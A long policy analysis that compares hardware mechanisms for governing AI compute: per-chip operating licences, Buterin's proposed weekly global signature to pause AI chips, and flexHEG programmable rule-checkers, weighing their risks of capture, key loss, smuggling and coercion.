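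The redundancy is meant to stop owners who physically attack their chips. An attacker would have to bypass most or perhaps all of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. If each attempt succeeded 99.9% of the time, only about 1 chip in 22,000 would survive 10,000 attempts, and about 1 in 150 would survive 5,000.

These odds assume that every block has to be attacked separately. Identical blocks share design mistakes, and a weakness in the signature method would let an attacker defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. But anyone who steals the issuer's key can unlock any chip that accepts it, however many blocks the chip has. The design has also not been built yet.

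If the issuer wrongly refuses an owner a licence, the redundancy makes matters worse because it leaves the owner no way around the refusal. Petrie also puts the issuer's public key in the wiring, so nobody can replace a corrupt issuer on chips already sold. In the firmware version, the manufacturer could name a new issuer in an update. This means the manufacturer could help owners, but a government could coerce the manufacturer as well as the issuer.

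Businesses already sell hardware that needs permission to do certain things. Under Intel On Demand, Intel sold server processors with some features switched off until customers paid to activate them. The rest of the processor worked without activation. Cisco also licenses its network equipment, and its *Smart License Security Whitepaper* describes a newer version of the system in which devices no longer have to contact Cisco's licence manager for day-to-day operation. Both arrangements show that companies can manage licences for individual devices, but neither makes all of a machine's work depend on frequent renewal.

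### What a licence can stop

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre and find 2,400 chips missing. The issuer can refuse to renew the licences for those chips, and the chips will stop working when their allowances run out, even if nobody finds them.

If a government bans a company that has already bought chips, the issuer can also cut that company off, which the 2023 US export rule could not do.

A licence can also limit the total computation a developer performs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so an issuer could hold the developer to that total by granting only 29 days' allowance. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that a national regulator or treaty body set such quotas. They call licensing a "pause button" because the authority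 could halt large-scale AI development even after the chips were in use.

However, a limit set in clock cycles restricts time rather than useful work. Nvidia rates the H100 at nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second, so a developer with very efficient software could do up to two and a half times as much work in the same 29 days. O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering operations or memory transfers instead. No such meter can distinguish training from answering customers' questions, so a developer could use an allowance meant for its chatbot to train a new model.

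An issuer still needs inspections or location checks to learn which chips to refuse, because licensing doesn't produce that evidence itself. Petrie notes that the owner of smuggled chips would have to apply under false pretences, but a false application looks much like a true one.

### A captured issuer and one rival

An official who wants to help a friend's AI company could use licensing to delay its main competitor. The competitor might have 100,000 H100s with weekly licences and be halfway through a training run. Petrie's licence applications can include questions about what the chips are for, which gives the official a pretext to ask for more detail about the work. If he signs no new licences while he waits for an answer, every chip in the cluster will stop within a week.

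The developer can save its progress, so it loses time but keeps the model. If each chip-hour is worth $2, the idle cluster costs $4.8 million a day. If a court took 60 days to restore the licences, the developer would lose $288 million and fall two months behind.

The official has less conspicuous options. He could send every renewal a day late, so that the chips work for seven days out of eight. A 90-day run would then take 102 days, even though he never refused a renewal. Or he could refuse one chip in each eight-chip server and blame an error in the records. If the training software needs complete servers, refusing 12,500 chips would idle all 100,000.

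The same official could protect a friend by continuing to sign for chips that he knows are in the wrong country. The Commerce Department, which is the most likely issuer of American licences, already deals with such cases. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) relays a New York Times report that a Commerce investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia suspected of smuggling, moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relies on another outlet's summary, reports instead that the Commerce inquiry was halted. Neither account establishes that anyone acted improperly, and Megaspeed says it follows export law. But the case suggests that an issuer could expect to hear from companies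 affected by its decisions.

Stealing the issuer's key would give a thief a different power from the official's. He could license any smuggler, but he could not use the key to order a chip to stop. To shut chips down, he would have to stop the issuer from granting licences, either by destroying every copy of the key or by cutting the issuer's communications. If the key were lost and the matching public key were built into the chips' wiring, the chips would never work again.

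Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft or loss doesn't affect them all. Licences should last at least several days, so that staff have time to restore communications or carry the messages on storage devices. These measures protect against accidents and saboteurs, but not against an issuer that chooses not to reply.

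| Question | Operating licence for each chip |
|---|---|
| What can the overseer order after the sale? | Grant or refuse each chip's next allowance, and set its size |
| Can the order single out one owner? | Yes, down to a single chip |
| Who can change the rule? | The issuer decides whom to license; in the firmware version the manufacturer can also replace the issuer |
| What if the overseer falls silent? | Every chip stops or slows when its allowance runs out |
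| What does it stop or reveal? | Stops all unlicensed work, and applications reveal whatever the issuer asks for |

Vitalik Buterin has proposed a single signature covering all chips, which would prevent the issuer from singling out an owner but still let it stop everyone's chips.

### Longer allowances and licences in advance

A longer allowance gives a wrongly refused owner more time to find help, but it gives a smuggler the same extra time, because the chip keeps running for the same period whatever the issuer's reason for no longer signing. The table covers a case in which the issuer starts refusing 10,000 smuggled H100s just after renewing their licences.

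| Allowance | Operations the smuggled chips can still perform |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10^26 |

A one-month licence is long enough to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but a lawsuit would usually take longer. The issuer could give trusted companies a one-year licence and others a one-week licence, but a corrupt official could then decide who counts as trusted.

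Long allowances are also less secure than they look, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off. An official who had just granted a year's allowance could wait for a power cut or a repair and then refuse to issue a new one.

Licences obtained in advance would solve this problem in the firmware version. An owner with 52 weekly licences in reserve could lose one in a power cut and load the next. But Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack on the system, because a regulator that wanted to halt dangerous work would have to wait until the stock ran out. He suggests regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

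Licences can't be stockpiled in the main version of the embedded design, because each one is valid only for a random number that the chip has already generated. One of Petrie's variants instead builds the number from the block's identity and a count of past licences. An issuer can predict that count, so it could sign licences in advance. The variant needs about 2,000 one-time fuses in each block for daily licences over five years.

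### Published refusals and courts

Publishing every refusal with its reasons would expose an official who turned down only one company. Exposing one who replied a day late would require the issuer to publish when it received and answered each application as well. Owners could keep signed receipts as proof of those dates. Competitors would also learn from these records how many chips a company was running, so companies might want them kept secret. The US government already withholds much of what it learns from export licensing, and the same rules might well cover chip licences.

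A court can order an issuer to sign a licence, rather than just shame it as publicity does. But the chips stop while the owner is still arguing the case, so an official who wanted a delay gets it even if he loses.

Under a bill promoted by the AI company Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have to bring its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release of an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A chip-licensing law could likewise require a judge's consent before the issuer refused a renewal.

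But such a law would work less well for chips than for models. If the government does nothing, a model's release goes ahead, but a chip without a licence stops working. An issuer that ignored the law and issued no licences would therefore still shut the chips down. A court could overcome this only if it had its own signing key that the chips accepted. Foreign owners would also depend on the courts of the country that had refused them licences.

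### Several issuers

If the chips accept several issuers, the number of signatures a licence needs determines how many issuers it takes to abuse the system. With n issuers and m required signatures, m corrupt issuers can license a smuggler, and n − m + 1 can deny an owner a licence by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so if n is fixed, raising m makes it harder to license smugglers but easier to block owners.

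Suppose each issuer has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed | Chance that captured issuers can starve an owner | Chance that captured issuers can license a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.1% |

Petrie recommends requiring several signatures for a licence to protect against stolen keys, and in 2024 gave two-thirds of the issuers as an example. With nine issuers, a thief would need six keys, but four issuers could stop a chip by refusing to sign.

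Requiring approval from two of three issuers looks like the best compromise, but only if the issuers are independent. Three agencies of one government answer to the same president or prime minister. Three governments would be harder to capture together, but each might have its own reasons to hold back the others' developers. Any two that shared a rival could deny it licences without anyone having bribed or coerced them.

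Of these safeguards, only independent issuers can keep a victim's chips running indefinitely. Long allowances and stockpiles only delay a shutdown, and they also delay shutdowns ordered by an honest regulator.

### Representative Foster's licensing proposals

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in Congress who was a particle physicist and has designed chips, has supported licences of this kind since at least May 2025, when he described a planned bill to Reuters. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that the bill would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Reuters described the start-up lock as technically harder than tracking, and Foster said it was time to begin discussing both.

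The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, includes only the tracking. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that some technology policy experts worried that even tracking could lead to more intrusive controls. Foster wanted both controls from the start, so his position is not an example of one leading to the other.

In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, the bill would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, and a licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. Foster expects more support than in 2025. Infobae reports that he thinks the Megaspeed affair, which led Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang to resign briefly, won over colleagues.

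The announcement does not specify how often a chip would need permission. A chip that checks its licence only when it starts or connects could run for months between checks, and a captured issuer could not stop it until the next check. A meter that counts down to zero would let the issuer stop the chip whenever the meter ran out. Checking only at startup or connection would be less effective against smugglers, who could keep their machines running, but safer for everyone else.

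Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026, Foster's licences will still need a separate law. Nvidia said in 2025 that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A licensing law would at least be public, but an issuer whose key could be lost or destroyed would still be the kind of vulnerability Nvidia warned about.

Petrie hoped that manufacturers would accept licences in return for permission to sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. Congress is not offering that bargain for China. According to Eastland, congressional leaders have cleared the AI Overwatch Act for inclusion in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. The Overwatch Act is intended to block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

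## Buterin's proposal for one weekly signature covering all chips

If each licence works on only one chip, the issuer can cut off a single rival by withholding that rival's licences. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposed a licence that would work on every chip or on none.

Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. "D/acc" is his name for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't concentrate power. Critics had told him that dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, before such defences were ready, and that someone therefore also had to slow the dangerous work. He first proposed making those who use, supply or develop AI legally liable for harm. He also proposed a hardware switch in case something more "muscular" proved necessary.

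The switch would apply to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices. A trusted component would let each chip run only if it received weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If AI began to look catastrophically dangerous, the bodies could stop signing and cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Buterin thinks that a year of preparation at wartime urgency could be worth a century of complacent work. Windows Central reported the idea under the name "global soft pause button".

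### One message for every chip

Each chip would check the signatures as it would for any operating licence. In Petrie's design, the signed message contains a random number from one chip. A message that works on every chip would have to contain something else, perhaps the number of the week. An owner could copy the message from a competitor or a website. One file would serve a cluster of 100,000 chips, and staff could carry it into a data centre with no outside connection. Owners would not have to apply for the signatures, and the signers would not need a register of owners, so the signers would learn nothing about anyone's work.

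A shared message prevents selective denial only if the signers publish it. Three colluding signers could send it privately to one company, which would have an incentive to keep it secret. Buterin suggests, as an optional extra, that chips require proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy and nobody can alter unnoticed. Without that check, owners would have to trust the signers to publish.

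Buterin doesn't specify how a chip would know which week it is. If a chip accepts any message with a higher number than the last one it used, then after two years in storage it could run for two years into a pause, using the 104 messages it missed. An internal clock would prevent this, but it would need a battery, and the chip's owner might tamper with it.

| Question | One weekly signature for all chips |
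|---|---|
| What can the overseer order after the sale? | Another week of work for all chips, or a halt for all |
| Can the order single out one owner? | No, if the chips accept only published signatures |
| Who can change the rule? | Nobody, if it is in the wiring; otherwise whoever signs the firmware |
| What if the overseer falls silent? | Every chip stops within about a week |
| What does it stop or reveal? | Stops all equipped chips together, reveals nothing |

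Buterin thinks the annoyance of having to connect chips to the internet every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. This is weak protection, because most phones and laptops are online every day and could fetch the signature automatically.

### Exemptions for armed forces

Buterin thinks that if a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, a military will most likely have built it. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, from any safety rule. A law that orders owners to shut down their chips can easily include such an exemption. With a shared signature, though, a message that kept an army's chips running would also keep everyone else's running. All three bodies must sign, so the two with military ties could not overrule the third.

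He contrasts this with export controls, which are based on the assumption that only one's own side deserves trust. If the world has to limit computing power, he wants the limit to apply to everyone equally.

The argument works only for chips that have the check and can't lose it. If the check were in firmware, a manufacturer could sign an exempt version for its own government, and even if it were in the wiring, an army could order chips made without it. One critic on X called the whole plan naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it easier than other kinds of pause, because a defector would have to spend months making new hardware rather than just flip a few switches. That is a good answer for a government that changes its mind in the middle of a crisis, but it doesn't cover one that ordered unrestricted chips years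 earlier.

A pause would also make a secret stock of chips far more valuable, and the gain from cheating would grow as more of the world complied. Suppose 98% of the world's AI computing power needs the signature, 1% is in consumer devices and one army has hidden the remaining 1%. When the signatures stop, the army's share of working computing power rises from 1% to 50%. If its government also controls one of the three bodies, it can start the pause itself.

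Buterin would verify compliance through random inspections. An inspector could pick a chip, withhold new signatures from it and see whether it stopped within a week. This would expose a chip that doesn't check for signatures, but not one with a secret command that overrides the check. Inspectors also can't pick chips from a military site they don't know about, so they would have to count chips as they left the factory.

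Chips made before the rule would also keep running. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, those chips would still provide 10% of it after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. A 90% cut would therefore be impossible for the first 3.3 years. Developing such mechanisms would take another 18 months to four years beforehand, according to Ansari's source. Buterin was answering people who expected dangerous AI within about five years, so the switch might barely be ready in time. Until then, a pause would favour whoever owned the most old chips.

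### The arithmetic of three signers

If each of the three bodies has an independent 10% chance of capture, the odds of abuse are the same as for three issuers of chip-by-chip licences. When all three must sign, the chance that captured bodies can wrongly halt the chips is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, and the chance that they can wrongly keep the chips running is 0.1³ = 0.1%. When any two signatures are enough, the chance of either abuse is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. But refusing the shared signature stops industrial AI worldwide, while refusing a chip-by-chip licence stops only one owner. Buterin's choice to require all three signatures suits someone who fears runaway AI more than a wrongful halt, because one honest body could start a pause and keep it going for two years, whatever the other two wanted. It also carries a high risk of wrongful halts. If the 10% is an annual risk, the chance that someone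 captures at least one body during a chip's five-year life is 79%.

The three bodies may not be independent. One powerful government might coerce all of them, or one intruder might exploit a flaw that their software shares. The middle column below assumes a 5% chance that a common cause captures all three at once, plus enough separate risk to bring each body's total to 10%.

| Abuse | Independent capture | Partly shared cause | Always captured together |
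|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful halt, all three must sign | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| Improper continuation, all three must sign | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Either abuse, any two suffice | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |

When all three bodies must sign, a shared cause of capture makes a wrongful halt less likely but improper continuation about 50 times as likely. When only two must sign, it makes both more likely. Choosing bodies with rival backers could have the opposite effect. If no two bodies could be captured at the same time, requiring two signatures would prevent both abuses, while requiring three would carry a 30% risk of a wrongful halt.

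The two-signature rule also makes accidental shutdowns rarer. Suppose each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing any given week because of a strike, a power cut or a cyberattack. The world's chips would stop by accident about once every 6.4 years if all three bodies had to sign, but only about once every 6,400 years if any two were enough. The bodies could prevent most accidental halts by signing several weeks ahead, but a deliberate pause would then start several weeks late.

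### Two possible orders, enormous possible harm

Each week, the signers can only let all the chips run or stop them all. An official who wants to delay the main competitor of a friend's AI company would gain little from a halt, because the friend's chips would stop too. He could time the halt for when his friend has just finished a training run and the competitor is halfway through one, but he would need a pretext for stopping the whole industry.

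A saboteur or extortionist needs only one order to halt every chip that depends on the signature. If there are ten million such chips and the use of each is worth $2 an hour, a halt costs $480 million a day, or $175 billion a year. These figures cover only the rental value of the chips. Hospitals, banks and other businesses that rely on software running on them would also have losses.

A lost key could be even worse. If all three bodies had to sign and one lost its key, every chip could become permanently unusable. Replacing ten million chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion. Petrie's precaution of using different keys for different batches would limit the damage, but with ten batches, the signers could choose among 1,024 combinations of batches to keep running. If some batches went mostly to one customer, the signers could again selectively deny that customer the use of its chips.

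Buterin argues that the ability to pause the chips would do developers little harm until someone used it. That is true only while every signer remains honest and secure and signs on time.

### Why it can't enforce ordinary rules

Suppose the three bodies learn that a smuggler has 2,400 of the ten million chips. To stop the smuggled chips, the bodies would have to idle more than 4,000 lawful chips for each smuggled one. They would almost certainly let the smuggler carry on, and the smuggler would know this. The same applies to a developer that exceeds a limit on training or hides a training run from inspectors.

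The threat of a halt is more believable when the danger is extreme. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If a year's halt cost only the $175 billion of chip rental, it would be worth ordering if it removed a catastrophe risk of about 0.2%. If the true cost were 20 times as high, it would have to remove a risk of about 3.5%. Officials would rarely have evidence precise enough to tell a 0.2% risk from a 3.5% one, and they would face intense pressure to keep signing.

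The bodies could make the milder threat of signing only every other week, which would roughly halve the time everyone's chips could run. This threat would be easier to carry out but would still penalise compliant users along with violators. To stop only one violator, an overseer would also need separate licences, which would bring back the power to single out a rival.

### Restarting the chips

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay about pauses in general, argues that a pause would force safety researchers to work with weaker models. It also warns of a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AIs suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power. A hardware switch could make this more likely because it would leave the idle chips in place. After a 99% cut, the next signature would multiply the available computing power by a hundred, and developers would have had up to two years to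 plan how to use it. The signers could make the increase more gradual by signing only one week in ten at first.

A pause would also become less effective as it went on, because better methods would let the remaining chips do more. Buterin calls both liability and the switch stopgaps, and expects that within five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. He wants to use the time gained to strengthen defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

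### Buterin's later statements

*Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the senator had endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres in December 2025. Buterin replied on X that preparing a pause button would be better than slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025). The button would be able to cut computing power by 90% to 99%. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he supported treating very large clusters differently from consumer hardware.

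By November 2026 Buterin had become more favourable to an immediate slowdown. Voters in ten states had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and he wrote on X that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he argued that the delay would be short, because better algorithms should let today's data centres do within four years what larger ones could do in two. He also argued that the world could use that time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats, and that science would lose much less than a year for each year of delay in AI, because many other things also hold research back.

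Slower construction needs no new chip design and creates no key that someone could steal. But it leaves existing chips running, so it could not produce the sudden cut in computing power that Buterin wanted for an emergency.

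## Chips with a programmable rule-checker

A programmable rule-checker would examine the work a chip is doing and block only what its current rules forbid, whereas Buterin's weekly signature can only let all chips run or stop them all, whatever they are doing. The most detailed proposal for such a checker is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Its rules are software, so governments could cap the size of training runs one year and require safety tests the next without replacing any chips.

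*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, set out the basic requirements. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, later commissioned three reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. A report by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers agreements between countries.

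### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The rule-checker is a second chip, which its designers call the guarantee processor. It monitors the AI chip's instructions and data, compares them with the rules and can stop the work. For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose placing it on the only route by which data enters or leaves the AI chip, so an owner would struggle to bypass it or feed it false readings. They suggest building it into the network card that links a server to the rest of the cluster, because another company could then supply it without redesigning the AI chip.

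The guarantee processor is too small to repeat all of the AI chip's calculations, so the developer's software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor would redo a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne want it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

Both chips sit inside a secure enclosure. The simplest kind of enclosure shows inspectors if someone has opened it. This is enough for checking past work, but an owner who no longer fears being caught could open it and run anything. To enforce a rule on such an owner, the enclosure must disable the chip when opened. A mesh of fine wires in its walls could detect a cut and trigger a burst of high voltage, or ignite a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

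A limit on the total computation in a training run shows how a rule might work:

1. Each guarantee processor sets a counter to zero when its chip starts up.
2. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of counts, one for every chip whose work contributed to the data.
3. The receiving guarantee processor merges this list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.
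4. If the total passes the limit, the guarantee processors stop the run.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. Keeping a separate entry for each chip avoids this, and a list covering a million chips takes only about 30 MB.

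A developer could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would make unexplained data wait three months before the chips could use it. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a developer that restarted this way would need more than two years to reach 10^27.

### The case for rules that can change

The 2024 memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. It also requires that decision-makers have "maximum flexibility" to change the rules "without retooling the hardware".

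The first demand is there because a fine is no use after a catastrophe, and because countries that suspect each other of cheating will keep racing. The second reflects the wide range of rules governments might want. The memo's examples include limits on datasets, proof that a developer did not use certain training data, required safety tests during large training runs, and encryption that lets a model's weights work only on approved chips.

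The designers' best argument for making the rule-checker programmable is that AI methods change faster than the world's stock of chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in rule-checker would displace older chips from frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on it. Low-communication training went from models of 400 million parameters to one of 72 billion in about three years. A fixed cap on link speed could therefore be out of date before most chips had it. The operation count described above would still work, because it follows the data however slowly they travel, and engineers could load it onto chips they had designed before anyone knew it would be needed.

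A programmable checker can also be more precise than a fixed limit. It could allow climate modelling at full speed and require tests only for large AI models. The developer's data would stay on the chip, and outsiders would see only a signed statement that the work had followed the rules. The Institute for Progress, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argues that such statements could allow wider exports of AI chips, since sellers would no longer have to trust buyers' promises about how they would use the chips.

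Aarne and Petrie argue that governments will probably adopt flexHEG only if they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they will impose some form of oversight anyway. They add that public rules approved by several countries could be more private and harder for one country to abuse than export bans and compulsory reports.

This comparison assumes that flexHEG would replace the intrusive measures. The memo said it would remove the need for chip registers, location checks and human inspections. Less than a year later, Aarne and Petrie expected that governments would need a register and random inspections, at least at first, because nobody could fully trust the enclosures. Governments might therefore end up with both flexHEG and intrusive oversight.

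### Verification, agreed rules and discretion

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to use the same hardware. In a verification agreement, the chips run without restrictions and their owners prove what the chips have done. An owner can refuse to provide proof, but other countries may then retaliate. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and the same published rules bind everyone. Under discretionary enforcement, an authority can restrict particular chips for its own reasons, as the issuer of an operating licence can.

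| Question | Verification | Agreed rules | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the overseer order after the sale? | Nothing, but it can ask for proof | New rules, if enough signers agree | Restrictions on any chip |
| Can the order single out one owner? | Only by asking that owner for more | Not by name, if signers keep to the agreement | Yes |
| Who can change the rule? | The parties to the agreement | The required number of signers | The authority |
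| What if the overseer falls silent? | Chips keep running | Chips lock or fall back to basic rules when the current ones expire | Chips stop when their licences run out |
| What does it stop or reveal? | Stops nothing, reveals compliance or refusal | Stops forbidden work, reveals little | Stops whatever the authority chooses |

Rules are more predictable than discretion but can't cover every case. Searching a program for security flaws, for example, involves the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it. A guarantee processor can't distinguish the two uses, because the difference lies in what the user does afterwards. Aarne and Petrie therefore think discretionary licences might be useful for disabling chips that criminals have obtained, but acknowledge that a government could abuse them.

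They also compare how long verification and ruleset agreements would last. In their model, two rival powers either keep to an agreement, which each values at 1, or race for dominance. Winning is worth W, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a chance c of ending in catastrophe, and the first side to break the agreement otherwise wins with probability p, breaking it pays when

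W × (1 − c) × p > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (W = 1.5) and c is 10%, a side gains by breaking the agreement only if p is above 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold for p falls to 56%.

If one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can respond immediately because its own chips are unrestricted. Under a ruleset agreement, a country that had secretly found a way round the rules could advance quickly while its rivals' chips still obeyed them. This raises p, so Aarne and Petrie think verification agreements would probably be more stable. They admit a weakness in their model, which treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would disagree, so the model understates the temptation to break an agreement. Even so, the designers' own analysis supports using flexHEG for verification, which gives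 an overseer the least power.

### Safeguards against abuse

The designers would publish the plans for the guarantee processor and the code of every rule, so that experts from any country could search them for hidden commands. Dalrymple (2025), one of the designers, says in the talk *flexHEG* that hardware counts as flexHEG only if the chip's owner can trust it not to reveal the owner's secrets.

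A factory might not follow the open plans, so Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random one in a thousand finished devices. This has a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there are 100, and a single one might be enough to steal a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie also suggest other protections, including cameras in the factories and random allocation of devices to customers.

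New rules would need signatures from several parties. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each change. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so chip owners can't avoid new rules by keeping the old ones. If the signers can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current rules.

Petrie and Aarne also consider limiting the rules with a baseline ruleset that would always allow certain work, such as any computation on a small enough cluster. Chips would fall back to it when their current rules expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. But it would be very hard to build into early versions, and they point out that governments couldn't repair a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

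A ratchet would allow rules to become looser but never stricter. The simplest way to get one is to let owners refuse updates, since they would then install only those that give them more freedom. A ratchet protects very well against a corrupt overseer, but regulators must start with very strict rules because they can't add a restriction when a new danger appears.

### A rule change by five governments

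Suppose five governments can sign rules, any three signatures are enough for a change, and rules last three months. The current rule requires safety tests for any model that one data centre has trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers start splitting their runs among several data centres to stay below the limit. The governments respond as follows:

1. Engineers write a new rule that counts all the operations behind a model, wherever they took place, and publish the code.
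2. Each government's experts test the code and compare its hash with the others'.
3. Four governments sign. The fifth, whose companies benefit from the loophole, refuses.
4. Owners install the new rule. Each guarantee processor confirms that it has at least three valid signatures from different signers and a higher version number than the current rule.
5. Within three months the old rule expires, and any chip without the new one locks.

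The governments have closed the loophole on every equipped chip in the world without replacing any hardware, which no fixed mechanism could do.

Suppose one of the five wants to hold back a rival. It threatens two others with trade sanctions until they agree to sign whatever it proposes. The three then approve a rule that slows a type of model used mainly by the rival's companies. The published code makes the rule's purpose obvious, but the guarantee processors accept it because the signatures are valid. The rival's companies can keep the old rule for up to three months. After that, their chips lock unless they adopt the new one.

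Requiring all five signatures would prevent this, but the three governments could still refuse to extend the current rules. Who can do what depends on both thresholds:

| Signatures to change rules | Signatures to extend them | What three coerced governments can do | What one dishonest government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Impose a rule, or let every chip lock | Nothing alone |
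| 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Let every chip lock | Block any change |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Block any change | Block any change, or secretly keep its own chips on old rules |

Governments that depend on the same chips would hurt themselves by letting every chip lock, so their threat to do so is weak. The threat is much stronger if one of them has found a way to bypass its own guarantee processors, a danger that Aarne and Petrie raise themselves. With the last pair of thresholds, one honest government can keep everyone's chips running, but a dishonest one could also agree to a stricter rule in public and then quietly sign an extension of the old rule for a secret data centre.

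### Whether a locked procedure makes a chip narrow

As the example shows, requiring wide agreement to change a flexHEG chip's rules can make it as safe as a narrow chip only while there are too few corrupt signers to reach the threshold. A sealed cap on link speed doesn't depend on the signers' honesty, because no number of signatures can change it.

Petrie and Aarne's design also lets an update change the list of signers or the number of signatures that later updates need. Three coerced governments could use this to remove the other two from the list, turning a temporary majority into permanent control. Putting the list and the threshold in read-only memory would prevent this, but then nobody could replace a signer that had lost its key or fallen under another country's control.

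Limiting what a rule may contain helps more. For instance, fixed circuits could prevent any rule from reading a chip's serial number or location. Signers could then not directly target one owner's chips, although they could still restrict a type of model that only one owner used. Aarne and Petrie would like to ban rules that put particular countries at a disadvantage, but doubt that anyone can define such a ban precisely enough for a chip to check.

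A stricter design would let signers change only a number. Suppose the code that counts operations is permanent, and signers can only choose which of ten limits applies to everyone. They then have ten possible orders in each period and can't target anyone by name. If the lowest limit still allows ordinary work, they can't shut chips down either. This is nearly as safe as a fixed cap and more useful, because regulators can adjust it. But it is still a narrow mechanism, and it could not have closed the loophole in the example unless its designers had foreseen that loophole.

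The signers could go further and destroy their keys after agreeing on the first rules. This would prevent later governments from misusing the update procedure, but nobody could correct mistakes in the rules or update them as they became outdated.

Even with its rules frozen, the chip would be riskier than one with slow links. A guarantee processor has access to all the data and can stop the work, so a hidden flaw in it would let an attacker do both. Petrie and Aarne warn that a country involved in the design could plant a flaw that shuts chips down on a signal. A subtler flaw could introduce small errors that spoil a rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment.

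### Complexity and the single point of failure

Complicated software usually contains mistakes, and an attacker needs only one. The designers respond that the guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, and therefore easier to check. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a 2013 to 2017 project of the US military research agency DARPA, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs.

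That reply works better for the basic software than for the rules. A mathematical proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification captures every dangerous training run. Some rules, such as a ban on a particular training method, might depend on recognising patterns in the computation. Petrie and Aarne expect such tests to flag some permitted runs and miss some forbidden ones, and note that a determined developer could keep altering a forbidden run until it passed. The designers' reply is much more convincing for simple rules, such as a limit on the number of operations.

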